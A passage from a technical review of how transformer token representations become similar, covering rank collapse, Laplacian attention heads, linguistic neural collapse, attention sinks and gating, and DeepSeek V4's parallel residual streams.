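But the networks needed a much higher α to recover. They had collapsed by the time α fell to 0.02 to 0.03, but recovery took an α of at least 0.25 in the 12-layer networks and nearly 1 in the 24-layer networks. Raising α to 0.3 straight away rescued most of the 24-layer networks, but none recovered when it was raised 500 or more steps later.

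The networks that recovered their rank still had a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of healthy ones, although lost training time may explain some of that gap. A different experiment showed even more clearly that regaining rank does not necessarily restore performance. Multiplying the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps, with the residual connection intact, also lowered the rank. All eight networks regained it without treatment, but their loss stayed 0.86 to 1.04 nats above that of copies trained normally.

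The experiment shows how much collapse harms a model, not how likely it is in ordinary training. At an α of 0.03, every 12-layer network kept its rank, and heavy weight decay or large starting weights did not cause collapse while the residual connection was intact. Post-LN networks can collapse even without a weakened residual connection. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) reports that causal attention makes tokens more similar at the start of training and that feed-forward layers undo little of this. As the vectors grow before rescaling, the gradient to early layers weakens, which makes the collapse difficult to reverse. The loss again stays near that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. The paper doesn't explain why similarity rises sharply at a particular training step.

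A brief loss of rank can be harmless. In 24 of 26 healthy runs, Hofmann and Mäder saw the rank dip below their collapse threshold in the first 160 steps and recover by step 550. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar drop, then a partial recovery, in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

### Heads that pass on a difference

Zhang and Papyan give a model a direct way to make tokens more similar. An ordinary head adds M times the attended average to token i. Their Laplacian head adds M times the token's deviation from that average:

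x_i → x_i + M (x_i − Σ_j a_ij x_j)

This replaces the matrix of attention weights, P, with I − P, which graph theorists call a Laplacian, and adds no parameters.

If each of the earlier tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other, their attended averages are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). If M is minus the identity, the head subtracts each token's deviation from its average, which moves the token to that average. The distance between the tokens falls from 1.41 to 0.28, and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.92. If M is the identity, the tokens move apart to (1.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 1.4), with a distance of 2.55 and a cosine of −0.53.

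For M = αI, the Laplacian head multiplies the difference between the tokens by 1 + 0.8α and leaves their sum unchanged. An ordinary head with the same weights multiplies the difference by 1 + 0.2α and the sum by 1 + α. The ordinary head could also bring the tokens to a distance of 0.28, but only with a strongly negative α. With α = −4, for example, they would land at (−1.4, −1.6) and (−1.6, −1.4). One Laplacian head can produce the literal pull that otherwise took two heads.

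Zhang and Papyan trained models with a fixed number of Laplacian heads per layer and otherwise used the same training recipe. The table shows the best average result for each model. Bits per byte measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary heads only | Best with Laplacian heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B, images | ImageNet accuracy | 81.45% | 82.73% (3 of 12 heads) |
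| 135 million parameters, text | Bits per byte | 0.8775 | 0.8741 (all 6) |
| 477 million parameters, text | Bits per byte | 0.7624 | 0.7570 (all 10) |
| 1.45 billion parameters, text | Bits per byte | 0.6850 | 0.6790 (all 15) |

The gains for text are small, 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, but grow with model size. With Laplacian heads, the token vectors also became more alike. In the ImageNet model, the mean cosine similarity between patches of one image rose steeply with depth, while in the ordinary model it stayed low in every layer. In the language models, fewer directions accounted for 99 per cent of the variance among the tokens of a text.

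An image classifier can discard many of the differences between patches because they all share one label, but a model that labels each region has to give different patches different labels. Zhang and Papyan tested this with smaller vision models trained without labels. Making three of the six heads Laplacian raised the score on a region-labelling benchmark from 30.27 to 32.11, but making all six Laplacian gave 30.04, about the same as with none. Even for ImageNet classification, accuracy was lower with twelve Laplacian heads (82.32 per cent) than with three.

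These experiments don't prove that the smoothing caused the gains, because a Laplacian head also adds M x_i, a transformed copy of the token's own vector. An ordinary head can add this copy only by attending to that token. Testing a head that adds the copy but keeps the ordinary sign for the average would show how much of the gain comes from the copy.

### Tokens with the same next word

Image classifiers can develop a useful kind of similarity called neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. If training continues after the classifier makes no more errors, the last-layer vectors of each class gather at their average. The class averages spread as far apart as they can, with the same angle between every pair. Measured from their common centre, the averages of C classes have a cosine of −1/(C − 1) with one another, so the averages of three classes form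 an equilateral triangle. The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average, and choosing a label becomes the same as choosing the nearest average. Laplacian heads moved the vision models toward this arrangement.

For a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens. Wu and Papyan (*Linguistic Collapse*, 2024) trained 230 small models on simple synthetic stories to see whether the same geometry appears. The conditions were unfavourable because the vocabulary had 29,233 tokens and the vectors had at most 1,024 dimensions, so the class averages could not all be equally far apart. Some tokens are also far more common than others, and the same context can have different continuations. For example, more than half of the texts began with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continued with a comma.

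The larger and longer-trained models still moved part of the way. Vectors with the same next token gathered more tightly relative to the distance between groups, and the group averages spread more evenly. Both changes were associated with lower validation loss. To check whether model size explained this, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one two-layer model with the data in different orders. The evenness of the averages explained 49 per cent of the variation in loss among the copies, with a p-value of 0.0002. The tightness of the groups explained 19 per cent, with a p-value of 0.0485, which is weak evidence because they tested seven properties. For these small models, the evidence linking good prediction to separation between groups is stronger than the evidence linking it to tightness within groups.

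Linguistic collapse would make tokens with the same next word alike, but not all the tokens in a text. For example, a text might have 100 tokens and 50 different next words, each following two of the tokens. If the two tokens in each pair have the same representation and different pairs are at right angles, the groups have collapsed completely, but the text has a mean pairwise cosine of 0.01 and an effective rank of 50. Both numbers would be 1 if the whole sequence collapsed. In the 1.45-billion-parameter language models, adding Laplacian heads reduced the share of variance within groups of tokens with the same next word and increased the share between groups.

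The collapsed networks had also lost the separation between groups. A model could also cluster its tokens through most of its depth and separate them near the end, as in the trained dynamics that Isobe and colleagues analysed. Similarity between tokens in the middle layers is therefore not enough to show that a model will predict badly.

### Does any model that scores and averages do this?

Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, argues that attention sinks and loss of rank are not peculiar to transformers. On this account they arise in any model that scores a set of sources and averages them by score. The argument starts from the squared distance between a query q and a key k:

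‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q·k

Ranking keys by dot product is the same as ranking them by closeness to the query only if all keys have the same length. For example, the query (1, 0) is identical to the key (1, 0) but has a larger dot product with the key (3, 0). Balasubramanian predicts that models compensate for this mismatch by concentrating their weights on a few sources and their keys in a few directions.

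The concentration appears widely. In nine GPT-2 and Pythia models, the average largest attention weight passed 0.2 within the first 9 to 25 per cent of the layers. Mamba and RWKV, which carry information forward through a recurrent state, reached the same level later and peaked lower. A model with attention residuals, which averages over earlier layers, gave its top source 64 per cent of the weight, compared with 24.5 per cent for an even split. In Mamba, a gate controls how strongly each token enters the state. Replacing that gate with its average value removed the concentration, which is good evidence that scoring causes it.

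The explanation based on key lengths is weaker. The attention-residual model normalises its keys to equal length, so its dot products rank them exactly as distance does, but it still concentrates. Balasubramanian accepts that concentration does not require keys of different lengths. The rank measurements in the transformers were made on keys, which have only d_h entries, so they do not show that whole token vectors collapse.

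Balasubramanian also does not claim that the collapse in rank is always harmful. Graph networks with learned attention lost more rank than matched networks with fixed averaging on all three datasets tested, but fixed averaging was more accurate on only one of them. The paper leaves open whether designers should correct the collapse or exploit it.

### Gates that let a head add almost nothing

A head with nothing useful to add can put most of its attention on a sink, or a gate can scale down its output. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each number in a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which a learned matrix computes from the attending token's vector. This cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the gated model also scored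 58.8 on a test with 128,000 tokens of context, compared with 31.7 without gates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that gates remove sinks only if the gates respond to the current context, which suggests that a sink acts as a makeshift gate.

A gate can also keep tokens more distinct by weakening the nearly identical vector that tokens receive when they attend to the same sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* compared the attention output of a one-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after its gates. The gates raised the effective rank and weakened the directions that came from sinks more than other directions. But the more varied vectors did not help simple linear predictors of the next token, which did about equally well on versions of a 410-million-parameter model trained with and without gates. Outside language, Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Capacity-Controlled Global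 Attention for Graph Transformers* that gated models kept 73 per cent of their initial diversity after 16 layers, against 51 per cent for ungated ones, and were more accurate on five benchmarks.

Moderately reducing attention to punctuation and special tokens can improve a model more than reducing it strongly. *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) averages eight sets of attention scores before the softmax, which reduces attention to these tokens without eliminating it. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised the average score on eight language tests from 47.2 to 48.9 when used in the upper half of the layers, and to 48.2 when used in every layer. The Differential Transformer, which subtracts one set of attention weights from another and can give such tokens negative weight, scored 47.6.

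### Parallel residual streams

The parallel streams in DeepSeek's V4 models address similarity between layers rather than between tokens. *FLUID* (2026) explains that strong residual connections make neighbouring layers produce similar vectors for the same token, so depth adds less than it could. V4 uses one of a family of designs called Hyper-Connections, which keep parallel copies of the residual stream and let the model learn how much each layer reads from and writes to each copy.

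Models don't always spread computation across the copies. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that one stream often dominates in small models, and that giving the streams different starting points improved performance. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found that a typical attention or feed-forward step in DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about two of its four streams, and that the dominant stream changed with depth. Turning off the mixing between streams raised perplexity by 41 per cent in the first 22 layers, but by only 1.9 per cent in the remaining 21.

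V4 requires the rows and columns of each mixing matrix to sum to 1, and *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that this constraint also reduces the gain from mixing. Separate streams might let a model make tokens more similar in one stream and keep them distinct in another. Zhao and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.40 between V4-Flash's streams, but this doesn't show whether that happens, because it compares copies of the same token rather than different tokens.

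### Do the two views contradict each other?

They start from the same arithmetic. *Wavy Transformer* (2025) treats oversmoothing as a flaw and describes it with the equation

dX/dt = AX − X

where X holds the token vectors and A the attention weights. Each token moves toward its attended average, and over many layers the differences disappear. A Laplacian head with M as minus the identity takes one step of exactly this kind. But the equation smooths every dimension in every layer, whereas a Laplacian head acts within at most d_h dimensions, and training decides how strongly it acts and in which direction. Ordinary attention doesn't follow the equation either, since it adds the average without subtracting the old vector.

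The findings on harm and help are compatible because tokens with different correct predictions became nearly identical in the collapsed networks, whereas the models with Laplacian heads made tokens with the same correct prediction more alike relative to the others.

Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary transformers make their tokens too similar or not similar enough. Laplacian heads improved language models while concentrating the token vectors in fewer directions, whereas gates improved them while spreading the attention output over more directions. Both sides can be right if gates mainly remove what attention sinks add to every token and Laplacian heads mainly remove differences among tokens with the same next word. Neither side trained a model with both changes, and their rank measurements are not directly comparable because the gate results describe the attention output and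 the Laplacian results describe the whole token vector.
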